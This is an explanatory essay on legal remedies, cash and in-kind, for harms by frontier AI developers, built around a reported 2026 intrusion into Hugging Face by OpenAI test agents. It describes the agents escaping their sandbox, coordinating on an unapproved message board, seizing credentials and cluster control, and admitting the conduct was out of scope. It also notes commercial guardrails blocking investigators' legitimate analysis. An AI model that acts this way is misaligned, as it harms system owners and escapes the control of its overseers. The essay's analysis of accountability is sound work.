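# Restitution and in-kind remedies for harms caused by frontier AI developers

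## What happened at Hugging Face, and what did it ask for?

When a company's conduct injures someone, courts usually order the company to pay damages, a sum that matches the victim's loss as nearly as the court can estimate. An in-kind remedy consists of goods, services, data or work instead of cash. For example, polluters have restored wetlands, and drug companies have supplied overdose medicine as part of opioid settlements.

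Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, could owe either kind of remedy. The case for remedies in kind is that a harmful act by an AI system often reveals a danger that many people besides the victim face, and the developer has things those people need and cannot easily buy, such as the record of what the system did. The case against is that such remedies are hard to value, let the developer offer whatever burdens it least, and may do nothing for the victim.

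In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets. Agents are programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, responded with a public request instead of a lawsuit. He asked OpenAI for the agents' records and for $100 million of computing power, which other people would use to build defences.

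### The intrusion

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had deliberately lowered their guardrails and put the models in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The models left the sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to get secret information that would help them in the test.

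Three outside researchers later spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying how the agents had behaved. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents used the board between July 7 and July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack.

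Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (the keys and passwords its services use). The company had found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public, but it had not yet finished checking whether the intruder had touched customers' or partners' data. The agents had much wider access than that list suggests. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), by the programmer Willison, notes that they gained administrator control over several of Hugging Face's computing clusters in under 13 hours. The difference between what the agents could access and what they are known to have reached matters for remedies, because damages are based on the loss a victim can prove, not the loss an intruder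 could have caused.

At that point nobody at Hugging Face knew whose agents these were. Its engineers had a log of more than 17,000 events and still could not tell which model was behind them. OpenAI found out more or less by accident. Willison took the dates from a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in August:

- On July 16, after the announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI.
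- On July 19, OpenAI's staff identified an attack by agents on the company's own systems and started revoking the credentials involved.
- On July 20, they asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that the investigation had turned up. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, because the intruder had used them. OpenAI then realised that the two incidents were one.

OpenAI disclosed its role the same week, which is how Hugging Face learned whom it might sue. If OpenAI had not looked, or had kept quiet about what it found, Hugging Face might have had no one to sue for its loss.

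A plaintiff's lawyer would also use the timeline to argue that OpenAI was at fault. Agents had already caused an outage on one of the company's internal systems on July 4, after which it revoked credentials and repaired a flaw. By July 8 the agents had found a new way to communicate.

### The two demands

Delangue posted the demands on X. TechCrunch reported them on July 26, and Constantin (2026) described them the next day in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*.

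One of Delangue's demands was that OpenAI publish the agents' execution traces, so that researchers everywhere could learn from the attack. He called this policy "radical transparency". Execution traces are step-by-step records of what an agent read, wrote and did. They are one kind of forensic record, a category that also includes system logs and any other evidence of how an incident happened.

Delangue also asked OpenAI to commit "$100 million worth of computing power", with which the Hugging Face community would build cyber defences. That could mean machines, or compute credits: prepaid use of a company's computing power or models, usually stated at list price. The request extended to models as well as hardware, since Delangue wanted the work done "with the best open and closed models", according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). (An open model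 is one whose weights anyone can download and run.)

Hugging Face's experience probably explains that detail. When its engineers tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the software could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The engineers then used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. A smaller victim might not have had the machines or staff to do this.

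It is unclear where the $100 million figure came from. The July 16 disclosure does not estimate Hugging Face's losses, so the figure cannot be checked against them. The sum was also intended for other people's defences, so it need not match those losses.

### Why not sue?

Delangue's stated reasons concerned the scale of the event, not the merits of a lawsuit. "The first autonomous agent cyberattack is an unprecedented event," he wrote. "It deserves an unprecedented response!" TechSpot reported that he wanted people to treat the incident as a problem for the whole field rather than one company's failure.

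Some security researchers rejected that framing and blamed human error, in particular a test environment that OpenAI may not have isolated properly. If they are right, the incident looks more like ordinary carelessness, for which ordinary damages are a reasonable fit. The case for an industry-wide response would be weaker but would not disappear, because other developers also test capable agents and some of them will make mistakes with their sandboxes. But human error would undermine any suggestion that everyone else should share the cost of OpenAI's mistake because the attack was novel.

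Delangue left other considerations unstated. Fortune (2026) described the law as unclear on whether OpenAI's agents count as an extension of the company or as entities in their own right, a question a defendant could have argued for years. The magazine also pointed out that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and that its handling of the affair would probably affect the price. This gave a public demand some leverage without court involvement.

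Asking for compute in public does not waive a legal claim. Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Delangue's choice did not bind anyone else, and California sued OpenAI over the attack in November 2026.

### What became of the demands

By July 29, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either demand. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of any later agreement, payment or outright refusal.

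OpenAI partly met Delangue's request for the traces, and had begun to do so before he made it. On July 24, it promised a technical report. The same day, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) described wider pressure from the industry. *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026) noted that [that report was in preparation]() when Delangue posted his request.

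OpenAI has since published the report, given the Black Hat talk and let the outside researchers in. Those steps gave the public several accounts of the traces, but Delangue had asked for all of the traces themselves, so that researchers would not have to rely on anyone's account. OpenAI does not seem to have done anything comparable about the computing power.

On September 3, seven weeks after the disclosure, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to acquire Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, wrote that Delangue had approached Nvidia, and promised that the platform would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's hardware. About $11.9 billion of the price goes to shareholders and up to $1 billion to an employee retention program, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

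The sale had not closed by December 4. The companies were aiming to close it in the first half of 2027, and regulators still had to clear it. In October, Stan (2026) wrote in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI.

The $100 million is less than 1% of the $12.9 billion purchase price, and with Nvidia behind it, Hugging Face would have less need of OpenAI's computers. Hugging Face would also struggle to argue that the intrusion ruined its business when Nvidia offered that much so soon afterwards. If Nvidia buys the shares, any claim against OpenAI would normally stay with Hugging Face, but Nvidia would decide whether to pursue it. The deal doesn't help developers elsewhere who fear the next attack and will receive none of the money.

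### The legal terms, applied to this case

Delangue's demands don't exactly match any of the standard remedies. The table lists the usual terms, with a hypothetical example of each involving OpenAI and its victims.

| Term | Meaning | Possible use here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Damages | Money a defendant pays a victim to make up for a loss | OpenAI pays for Hugging Face's staff time, outside specialists and rebuilt machines |
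| Restitution (civil) | A defendant gives back what it took or gained | OpenAI returns or deletes any internal data its agents copied |
| Restitution (criminal) | An offender makes good the victim's loss, on the order of a criminal court | A court convicts OpenAI and orders it to cover Hugging Face's costs |
| Disgorgement | A wrongdoer gives up its profits, whether or not they go to victims | OpenAI surrenders any profit it made from the intrusion |
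| Injunction | A court order to do something or stop doing it | A judge orders OpenAI to isolate its tests properly |
| Abatement | The removal of a public nuisance, or payment into a fund that removes it | OpenAI funds work that makes attacks by agents less dangerous to the public |
| Consent decree | A settlement that a court enters as its own order and can enforce | OpenAI agrees to release traces, and a judge signs the agreement |
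| In-kind remedy | Goods, services, data or work in place of cash | OpenAI supplies the traces or the computing power |

"Restitution" causes the most confusion because civil restitution is based on what the defendant gained, and criminal restitution on what the victim lost. In this case the two amounts could be very different. Hugging Face had to spend money rebuilding machines, replacing credentials and hiring forensic specialists, while OpenAI gained, at most, some information about a test. Disgorgement would probably yield little too, because it is hard to see what profit OpenAI made.

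Abatement is the legal remedy closest to the demand for computing power. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety, and a defendant who abates one pays to remove a continuing danger instead of paying for a past loss. It is unclear whether a court would treat the risk of attacks by AI agents as a public nuisance. Delangue did not argue that it is one, and he did not need to because he was not in court.

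An in-kind remedy is a form of compensation, not a separate legal ground, so it can overlap with several other remedies. An injunction might require a developer to hand over records, and a consent decree might require it to supply computing power. A court can enforce both. If OpenAI had simply replied "yes" to Delangue's post on X, there would have been no court order to rely on if the parties later disagreed about which traces counted or how to value the computers.

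### Who should receive the remedy?

Hugging Face was the direct victim, but even if OpenAI had granted both demands in full, Hugging Face would still have paid for its own investigation and repairs unless it also sought damages. Delangue's proposal was public-spirited, but it would also have benefited the company indirectly, because the people doing the defensive work would have been Hugging Face's own users.

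Other victims had less of a say than Hugging Face. The agents launched attacks from a sandbox that a customer of the cloud platform Modal had left open to the internet. Modal's chief technology officer said that the platform itself was not compromised. OpenAI acknowledged in an update on July 28 that its models had also used exposed credentials for accounts on other services, which it did not name. Fortune reported that four services were breached, but Claims Journal quoted OpenAI as describing something narrower, access "at the account-level". OpenAI also said it had found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. These account holders may have small losses, or none that they can measure. They could at least learn from the traces what the agents did with their accounts, but a compute fund for Hugging Face's community might never reach them.

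Many others face the same risk as Hugging Face, including its users (more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies, by Huang's count) and organisations that have never heard of it. Most of them have suffered no loss and so have no damages to claim, yet Delangue's demands would have helped them more than anyone else. They also have no obvious representative. They did not choose Delangue to speak for them, and he proposed to direct the help through a community that his own company hosts. A settlement meant to protect this wider group would need someone other than the victim to decide who gets the computing power, and some test of whether each project has a real link to the harm, which lawyers call a nexus. Tools for detecting intrusions by AI agents would meet that test, unlike free computing for whatever Hugging Face's users happened to be building.

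## What can a court order besides damages?

If Hugging Face had sued OpenAI and won, a court could have made OpenAI pay for the clean-up and perhaps change how it tests its models. It probably could not have made OpenAI give $100 million of computing power to other people. What a US court can order depends heavily on who is suing. A victim can get damages and an injunction, while a government can also get penalties, the defendant's profits and, under public nuisance law, money to remove a continuing danger. Federal law lists services to people other than the victim as a form of restitution, but only in criminal sentencing.

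### Computer-intrusion statutes

Hugging Face's most obvious claim is under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law (18 U.S.C. 1030). Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can sue, and a business usually qualifies by showing at least $5,000 of losses within a year. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring data and systems, so Hugging Face could probably recover the cost of its engineers' time and its specialists' fees. The two-year deadline to file falls around July 2028.

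The court can also grant an injunction "or other equitable relief", meaning orders that courts developed for cases where money is not enough. To get such an order, a plaintiff normally has to show that it faces harm that the order would prevent. Hugging Face could plausibly ask the court to order OpenAI to delete whatever its agents copied and to keep the agents off Hugging Face's systems. An order to give computers to thousands of strangers would be much harder to justify, because it would mostly protect people who are not in the case.

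California has its own anti-hacking law, Penal Code section 502. The owner or lessee of a computer or of data can sue under it without meeting a $5,000 threshold. Damages include the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything, so a company that needed to check its public models could recover that cost even if it found no tampering. A court can also award lawyers' fees and, for malicious violations, punitive damages.

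Under both statutes the money goes to the victim. A Hugging Face user could claim only if the agents got into that user's own data or computers and the user lost something as a result.

A harder problem for any plaintiff is proving OpenAI's state of mind. The federal Act generally requires intentional access, and section 502 requires a defendant to act "knowingly". OpenAI meant its agents to attack targets inside a test, but nobody has shown that anyone there meant them to attack Hugging Face. The federal Act also bars civil suits over negligently designed software, and OpenAI could argue that this covers a badly built sandbox. Hugging Face would answer that it is suing over a break-in, not a defective product it bought. The argument appears untested for AI agents.

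### AB 316 and the "autonomous AI" defence

In 2025 California passed AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, as Civil Code section 1714.46. Under this law, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29. LASST relies on AB 316 to argue that OpenAI is responsible for what the agents did because it both developed and used them.

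AB 316 removes a defence but does not create a new ground for suing. OpenAI can still argue that it could not have foreseen the attack, that its conduct did not cause a particular loss, or that someone else shares the blame, such as the Modal customer who left a sandbox open to the internet. AB 316 is also a state law, so a court hearing a claim under the federal Act would not have to apply it.

It also does not show whether OpenAI acted "knowingly". LASST has two ways to prove that. One is to show what OpenAI's staff knew. Bot Mutiny reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI took a compromised internal tool offline on July 5 and resumed the same evaluations on July 7. That is decent evidence of carelessness, but a court might want proof that staff expected the agents to break into other companies.

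The other way is to treat the agents' knowledge as the company's. Courts routinely do this with employees. If a clerk knowingly breaks into a rival's files as part of the job, the employer generally cannot plead ignorance. LASST points out that some of the agents described their own conduct, in their reasoning, as "out of scope and unethical". That description is close to an admission by OpenAI if a court treats the agents like the clerk, but it proves little about what OpenAI knew if the court treats them as tools. AB 316 does not settle which treatment is correct, and this seems likely to be one of the main disputes in the case.

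### California's Unfair Competition Law

LASST does not own any computer that the agents broke into, so it could not sue directly under section 502. It sued instead under California's Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code section 17200), which covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Plaintiffs can use a breach of almost any other law as the unlawful practice.

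The attorney general and certain local government lawyers can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without having lost anything, but a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. LASST says it lost staff time because its employees diverted "dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators and the public about the intrusion. That claim has some support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where the state's supreme court accepted that an organisation can lose money or property by diverting staff to counter a threat to its mission, as long as the work isn't merely preparation for the lawsuit.

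Private plaintiffs cannot get damages under this law, but they can get an injunction and civil restitution. LASST wants an injunction and its lawyers' fees. The injunction would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorisation, either directly or through its agents.

An injunction against knowingly doing this would add little, because OpenAI already has a legal duty not to do it. A judge could punish a breach as contempt of court, without a new lawsuit, but the word "knowingly" would leave the parties still disputing whose knowledge counts. An order to isolate test environments, or to have someone watch the agents, would give OpenAI specific steps to take, which a judge could check.

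LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the group stepped in because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not acting. A nonprofit like LASST can ask a court to prevent further intrusions, but it cannot recover the costs Hugging Face has already incurred.

### Who can take the profits?

California's supreme court further limited what private plaintiffs can recover in *Korea Supply Co. v. Lockheed Martin Corp.* (2003). Korea Supply expected a commission of more than $30 million if South Korea bought a military radar system from the manufacturer it represented. A competitor won the contract, allegedly with bribes and sexual favours, and Korea Supply sued for the competitor's profits under the Unfair Competition Law.

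The court refused, holding that a private plaintiff can recover only money or property in which it has an ownership interest. The profits had come from the South Korean government and had never belonged to Korea Supply, so handing them over would have been disgorgement, not restitution. (The court let Korea Supply pursue a separate claim for interference with its business.) For the same reason, Hugging Face could not use this law to collect OpenAI's earnings from a model that OpenAI tested carelessly.

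The attorney general is in a better position because AB 1366, which the legislature passed in 2023, lets the attorney general seek disgorgement under the Unfair Competition Law. The money goes into a state fund for victims of consumer fraud, so even a large award would not automatically pay for cyber defences.

The size of an award would depend on which profits count. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that California wants the profits from what it considers OpenAI's risky business practices generally, not just from the intrusion. If careless testing helped OpenAI release better models sooner, some revenue from those models might qualify. The state would have to separate that revenue from what OpenAI would have earned anyway, and OpenAI would try to subtract its large costs.

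Civil penalties are easier to calculate, though the total depends on what a court treats as one violation. The maximum under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each incident were one violation, the maximum would be little more than $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. But California also accuses the company of misleading the public, and courts have counted each misleading communication as a separate violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties for the deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh. Under either count, the penalties go to public treasuries.

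### What the pending suits ask for

Four suits now test parts of this law against frontier developers. None appears to have produced a ruling on the merits by early December 2026.

| Suit | Main legal grounds | What the plaintiffs want | Who would receive it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Florida v. OpenAI and Sam Altman, June 1 | Consumer protection, negligence, product liability, public nuisance | Injunctions; penalties of up to $10,000 per violation; damages, including treble and punitive damages; costs | The state receives the money; ChatGPT's users would get changes to the product |
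| LASST v. OpenAI, September 29 | Unfair Competition Law, based on the state's anti-hacking law | An injunction against unauthorised access; lawyers' fees; no damages | Owners of computers that agents might attack |
| Irreplaceable Education Fund and others v. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies, November 12 | Unfair Competition Law, with a public nuisance argument | An injunction against developing or deploying new frontier models | The public |
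| California v. OpenAI, November 16 | Public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law | Abatement; an injunction; disgorgement; penalties of up to $2,500 per violation | The public; penalties and profits go to public funds |

The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), filed five weeks before the Hugging Face attack, concerns harm to people who use ChatGPT, including suicides, violence and the collection of children's data. Open Class Actions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* explains that those users have no settlement fund to claim from because the state is suing on behalf of the public rather than a class.

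Florida expanded the case on September 28, asking the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent oversight. That motion is still pending, but according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company had paused training its most capable models after the filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards. The motion may not have caused the pause, but if it did, Florida got much of what it wanted before any ruling.

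The nonprofits go furthest, asking a judge to stop five companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The practices they call unlawful include building superintelligence and deploying systems that can hack other people's computers or escape their developers' control. LASST is among the plaintiffs' lawyers in this case too. A halt, if it held, would protect the people most exposed to the next attack, but it would not repair the damage from the last one or make anyone's computers more secure against existing models.

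California's case comes closest to Delangue's idea. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office argues that governments, businesses and members of the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments, which implies that developers should pay for those defences. The title doesn't list a defence fund among the remedies, but an abatement order could create one.

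OpenAI rejects both suits over the intrusion. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the attack "a serious incident" and LASST's case "completely without merit". In reply to California, he said the state appeared to be singling out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports the company has published. He also said OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general on industry-wide standards.

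The first part of that reply is weak as a legal defence, since a driver cannot escape a speeding fine by showing that others were speeding too. It is stronger as an argument about remedies, because if every large developer creates the same danger, it is odd for one of them to pay to protect the whole public. The second part matters because courts grant injunctions to prevent future harm. A company that has already fixed its testing can argue that there is little left to order, although California would reply that the attack on Hugging Face was one of many incidents.

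Bot Mutiny mentions two other pending cases. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, and another plaintiff accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Some plaintiffs, by contrast, want a court to stop frontier development.

### Could public nuisance law pay for defences?

In California, public officials can sue to abate a public nuisance. A private plaintiff can do so only if the nuisance injured it in some special way, which Hugging Face could probably show. The court can order the defendant to remove the danger or pay for its removal.

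*People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co.* is the best California precedent for a court-ordered fund. Ten cities and counties sued companies that had sold lead paint, which poisons children when it flakes or turns to dust in old houses. In January 2014 a trial judge ordered ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for inspecting homes and removing the hazard, rather than to residents. The companies argued that this was really damages. In 2017 an appeals court disagreed, because the fund would prevent future poisoning and would not compensate anyone for past poisoning. Under the trial judge's plan, the companies would also get back any money left after four years.

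The same appeals court made the fund much smaller by removing houses built after 1950 from the order. The companies were liable because they had promoted lead paint for indoor use while knowing that it was dangerous, and the court found too little evidence that they had done so after that year. The trial judge recalculated the fund at $409 million, and the companies settled for $305 million in July 2019. The litigation had lasted about 19 years, far longer than it takes an AI model to become obsolete.

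Courts elsewhere have been less willing to extend nuisance law. In 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million, the estimated cost of addressing the state's opioid epidemic for one year. Oklahoma's supreme court reversed the award in 2021. It held that selling a lawful product does not violate a right shared by the public, that the company did not control its drugs after selling them, and that liability on this theory could go on forever.

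Two Ohio counties had won about $650 million from the pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens and Walmart. In 2024 the state's supreme court decided that Ohio's product liability statute had abolished public nuisance claims based on the sale of products, including claims that seek only abatement. The court based its decision on the wording of that statute, so the decision offers little guidance on how a California court should rule.

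In California's opioid cases, a state judge in Orange County ruled for four drug manufacturers in 2021, but a federal judge in San Francisco ruled against Walgreens in 2022.

The objections that defeated the opioid claims are weaker against California's suit. OpenAI had not sold the agents. It was running them on its own systems for its own purposes, and it could have switched them off. This looks more like a factory whose tank has leaked into a river, a kind of case for which nuisance law has long been available, than a drug company whose pills have passed to a pharmacy. Florida has a harder task because ChatGPT is a product that millions of people choose to use.

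California still has to show that the agents threatened a right shared by the public. Hugging Face's servers are private property, and even many intrusions on private property do not necessarily amount to a public nuisance. The state responds that the danger extends to any computer or network connected to the internet. The *ConAgra* court found a public nuisance even though the lead paint was inside private homes.

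Even if the state wins on that point, it may not get a fund. The fund in *ConAgra* had an obvious use, because lead paint stays on the wall until somebody removes it. The attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, ended after about two and a half days. If the nuisance is OpenAI's unsafe testing, OpenAI can abate it by testing safely, without paying anyone else. To justify a fund, California would need to identify a danger that remains outside OpenAI after the company fixes its sandbox. Stolen credentials that still work would count, as would unrepaired weaknesses that the agents found in widely used software. A general rise in AI-driven hacking would be a much weaker basis, because criminals, foreign governments and other developers also contribute to it.

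The court that removed the newer houses from the lead paint order would probably have asked which defences were needed because of OpenAI's conduct. It might have approved a fund for finding and repairing what these agents exposed, but it would have been less likely to approve a general $100 million fund for cyber defence.

### Criminal restitution

Criminal law offers the clearest authority for payment in kind. A federal court must usually order restitution when it convicts someone of a property crime that caused an identifiable victim a financial loss. Under 18 U.S.C. 3664(f)(4), the offender can make restitution by returning property, replacing it or, if the victim agrees, providing services to the victim or to another person or organisation.

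This provision closely matches what Delangue asked for. If OpenAI were convicted and Hugging Face consented, OpenAI could supply computing power to people who build defences instead of paying cash. But the amount owed would stay the same. If Hugging Face lost $2 million, OpenAI would owe $2 million worth of services, and Hugging Face would have to give up the equivalent cash. A plea agreement could go further, since federal law lets the parties agree on restitution to people who are not victims of the offence.

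The recoverable loss may also be smaller than Hugging Face's actual spending. In *Lagos v. United States* (2018), a fraudster had cheated the lender General Electric Capital Corporation out of tens of millions of dollars. The lender then spent nearly $5 million on its own investigation and on taking part in the resulting bankruptcy case. The main restitution statute covers certain expenses of participating in "the investigation or prosecution of the offense". The Supreme Court unanimously held that this means government investigations and criminal proceedings, so the lender could not recover the cost of its private inquiry under that statute.

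Hugging Face began its own investigation before it knew who had attacked it, so *Lagos* would probably rule out restitution for much of that cost. The Court left open whether a victim can recover when the government asks it to investigate. Hugging Face would have a better argument for recovering the cost of repairs. In a civil suit under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, it could claim for both the investigation and the repairs.

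In criminal cases, judges must consider the federal sentencing guidelines for organisations but need not follow them. Under section 8B1.2, a judge can put a convicted company on probation and require it to reduce the risk that its offence will cause future harm. If the judge can reasonably estimate that harm, the judge can also order the company to set up a trust fund to address it. Section 8B1.3 lets a judge order community service designed to repair the harm from the offence.

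The US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, regards community service by a company as an indirect way of making it pay, and generally prefers that it pay directly. The Commission makes an exception for a company whose "knowledge, facilities, or skills" make it uniquely able to repair the damage. OpenAI fits that exception fairly well for the traces, because nobody else has the full record of what its agents did. It fits less well for computing power, which other companies also sell.

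All of this requires a conviction, and the four suits in the table are all civil. Prosecutors would have to prove criminal intent beyond a reasonable doubt, so the doubts about whether OpenAI acted "knowingly" would be harder to overcome than in a civil case.

### Legal systems that put restoration first

US courts usually consider money first, then whether another remedy is necessary, whereas German civil law starts with restoration. Section 249 of the German Civil Code requires a person who owes compensation to restore the situation that would have existed without the harmful event. Money replaces restoration if restoration is impossible, inadequate or disproportionately expensive. Owners of damaged property can also choose to receive the cost of repair, and many do.

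This could matter to some of the agents' other targets. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that California's complaint lists a German website, DseWiki, among the earlier incidents. A German owner with a valid claim could first ask for its systems and data to be restored. But section 249 restores the harmed person's position, so it would not require OpenAI to protect other websites.

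International law has a similar order of preference for wrongs between states. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state must first restore the earlier situation, unless that is impossible or wildly disproportionate, and then pay for any remaining loss. It may also have to guarantee that it will not repeat the wrong. These rules apply to governments, so Australia, whose government websites the agents also entered, could invoke them only if it could attribute the agents' conduct to the United States. On the known facts, the agents belonged to a private company running its own tests.

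## When does a remedy in kind work better than cash?

A legal rule that puts restoration first makes sense if the injured person mainly wants back what they had. But economists usually start by assuming that people know their own needs best, so money is the safest thing to give them. Hugging Face could use $1 million in cash to hire investigators, replace machines or rent computing power from OpenAI, but it could use $1 million in OpenAI's compute credits only to rent computing power.

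Cash is also easy to measure. If OpenAI promised another company $1 million in credits, the two would still have to agree on which models and machines the credits covered, at what prices, and when they expired.

### How much value does a gift lose?

The best-known estimate of the value lost by giving goods instead of cash comes from a study of Christmas presents. In *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas*, Waldfogel (1993) asked Yale undergraduates what their presents had cost and what they were worth to them, apart from sentimental value. In one survey, 86 students guessed that their families and friends had spent $438 on average, but said they would have paid only $313 for the same things. The average student valued the presents at 66.1% of their price. In a second survey, 58 students stated how much cash they would accept instead of each present, and the average rose to 87.1%. People usually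 demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so Waldfogel put the true figure between the two, estimating that gifts lost between a tenth and a third of their value.

Presents from friends kept nearly all their value, while those from grandparents, aunts and uncles kept less than two thirds. Grandparents seemed to know this, since 42% of their gifts were cash or gift certificates. A developer that has to compensate strangers knows roughly as little about what they want as an aunt does about her nieces and nephews, and unlike the aunt, it has a reason to choose whatever is cheapest for itself.

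These percentages come from a small group of students guessing at prices, and there is no reason to expect the same ones for computing power. The reasoning applies better, including two exceptions Waldfogel allows. First, a recipient who knows little about what is available may do better with a well-chosen gift than with money. A small company that has never faced an attack by AI agents might be in this situation. Second, a gift is as good as cash if the recipient would have bought at least that much of the same thing anyway. Hugging Face already needs a lot of computing power, so a modest supply of suitable credits would free up money for other uses.

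Companies that overcharge their customers often settle by giving them coupons for a discount on the same product. Polinsky and Rubinfeld (2008), in *The Deadweight Loss of Coupon Remedies for Price Overcharges*, found that these coupons lead people with little use for the product to buy too much of it before the coupons expire. The resulting waste can be as large as the waste from the overcharge. Compute credits that expire would probably have a similar effect, because people would run jobs they would never have paid for.

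Polinsky and Rubinfeld's *A Damage-Revelation Rationale for Coupon Remedies* describes a way for coupons to improve on cash. Each victim chooses between coupons and a smaller amount of cash. The victims who suffered most take the coupons and the others take the cash, so the defendant's total payment tracks the harm more closely than if everyone got the same amount of cash. This works only if the worst-hit victims value the coupons most. That is plausible for an overcharge, which costs the heaviest buyers the most, but much less so for an intrusion, where the company with the largest loss may least want to do more business with OpenAI.

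### When does cash fall short?

A remedy in kind works better than cash when the victim needs something that only the developer can provide. OpenAI holds the execution traces from the July attack. A victim with a large damages award could offer to buy them, but OpenAI could refuse or name any price. *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) describes a similar case. A manufacturer can send corrected software to machines it has already sold, as Tesla does with its cars, and courts in patent and copyright cases have sometimes ordered defendants to change products that customers already own. A car's owner could not buy that repair elsewhere.

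A wrongdoer may also be able to supply something more cheaply than the victim could buy it. Suppose a dollar's worth of a good or service, at list price, costs the developer *c* to provide and is worth *v* to the recipient. For cash, both are 1. Payment in kind does more good than cash per dollar spent whenever *v* is greater than *c*. A Christmas present usually fails this test because the giver pays the full shop price (*c* = 1) for something the student receiving it values at 66 to 87 cents on the dollar. A drug company that supplies overdose medicine from its own factory has a better chance of passing. So does an AI developer with idle computers, but not one that would have to turn away paying customers.

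Many of the people a developer harms or endangers will never sue, because their losses are too small to justify a lawyer or because nothing has happened to them yet. Pooling the money may help them more than paying each person, but it doesn't require a remedy in kind. Paying $5 to each of Hugging Face's 18 million users would cost $90 million and leave all of them as exposed as before, while the same sum spent on a shared tool for detecting rogue agents might protect them. The fund in the California lead paint case was a pool of cash, and a developer could pay into a similar fund for cyber defence without supplying anything itself.

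Recipients may also divert cash to other purposes. After the 1998 tobacco settlement, American states spent most of the money on things other than preventing smoking. Compute credits are harder to divert because they only buy computing power. But a recipient that already buys computing power can use the credits and spend the money it saves on something else, so the credits that are closest to cash in value to the recipient are also the easiest to divert.

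The case for a remedy in kind is therefore strongest for records and repairs that only the developer can supply. For computing power, it depends on the values of *c* and *v*.

### How much should the remedy cost the developer?

A remedy is supposed to make developers more careful as well as compensate the people harmed, and how careful it makes them depends on how much it costs them. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. If it expects to pay for only part of the harm, it will spend too little on precautions.

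Polinsky and Shavell (1998) conclude from this that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Let *H* be the harm and *p* the chance that the developer is held liable. If the developer pays *D* when it is held liable, its expected payment is *p* × *D*, which equals the harm when *D* is *H*/*p*. A developer that escapes liability half the time should therefore pay twice the harm when it is held liable.

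The July attack illustrates why *p* can be well below 1. Hugging Face learned who was responsible only because OpenAI came forward. Lemley and Casey discuss the same multiplier for robots and note that it is hard to apply in practice, because nobody has a good estimate of how many harms caused by a new technology go undetected.

Suppose the developer pays in compute credits. Let *H* be $20 million and *p* be 0.5, so the remedy should cost the developer $40 million. Let *c* be 0.3 and *v* be 0.6. These illustrative numbers are not estimates of Hugging Face's losses or OpenAI's costs.

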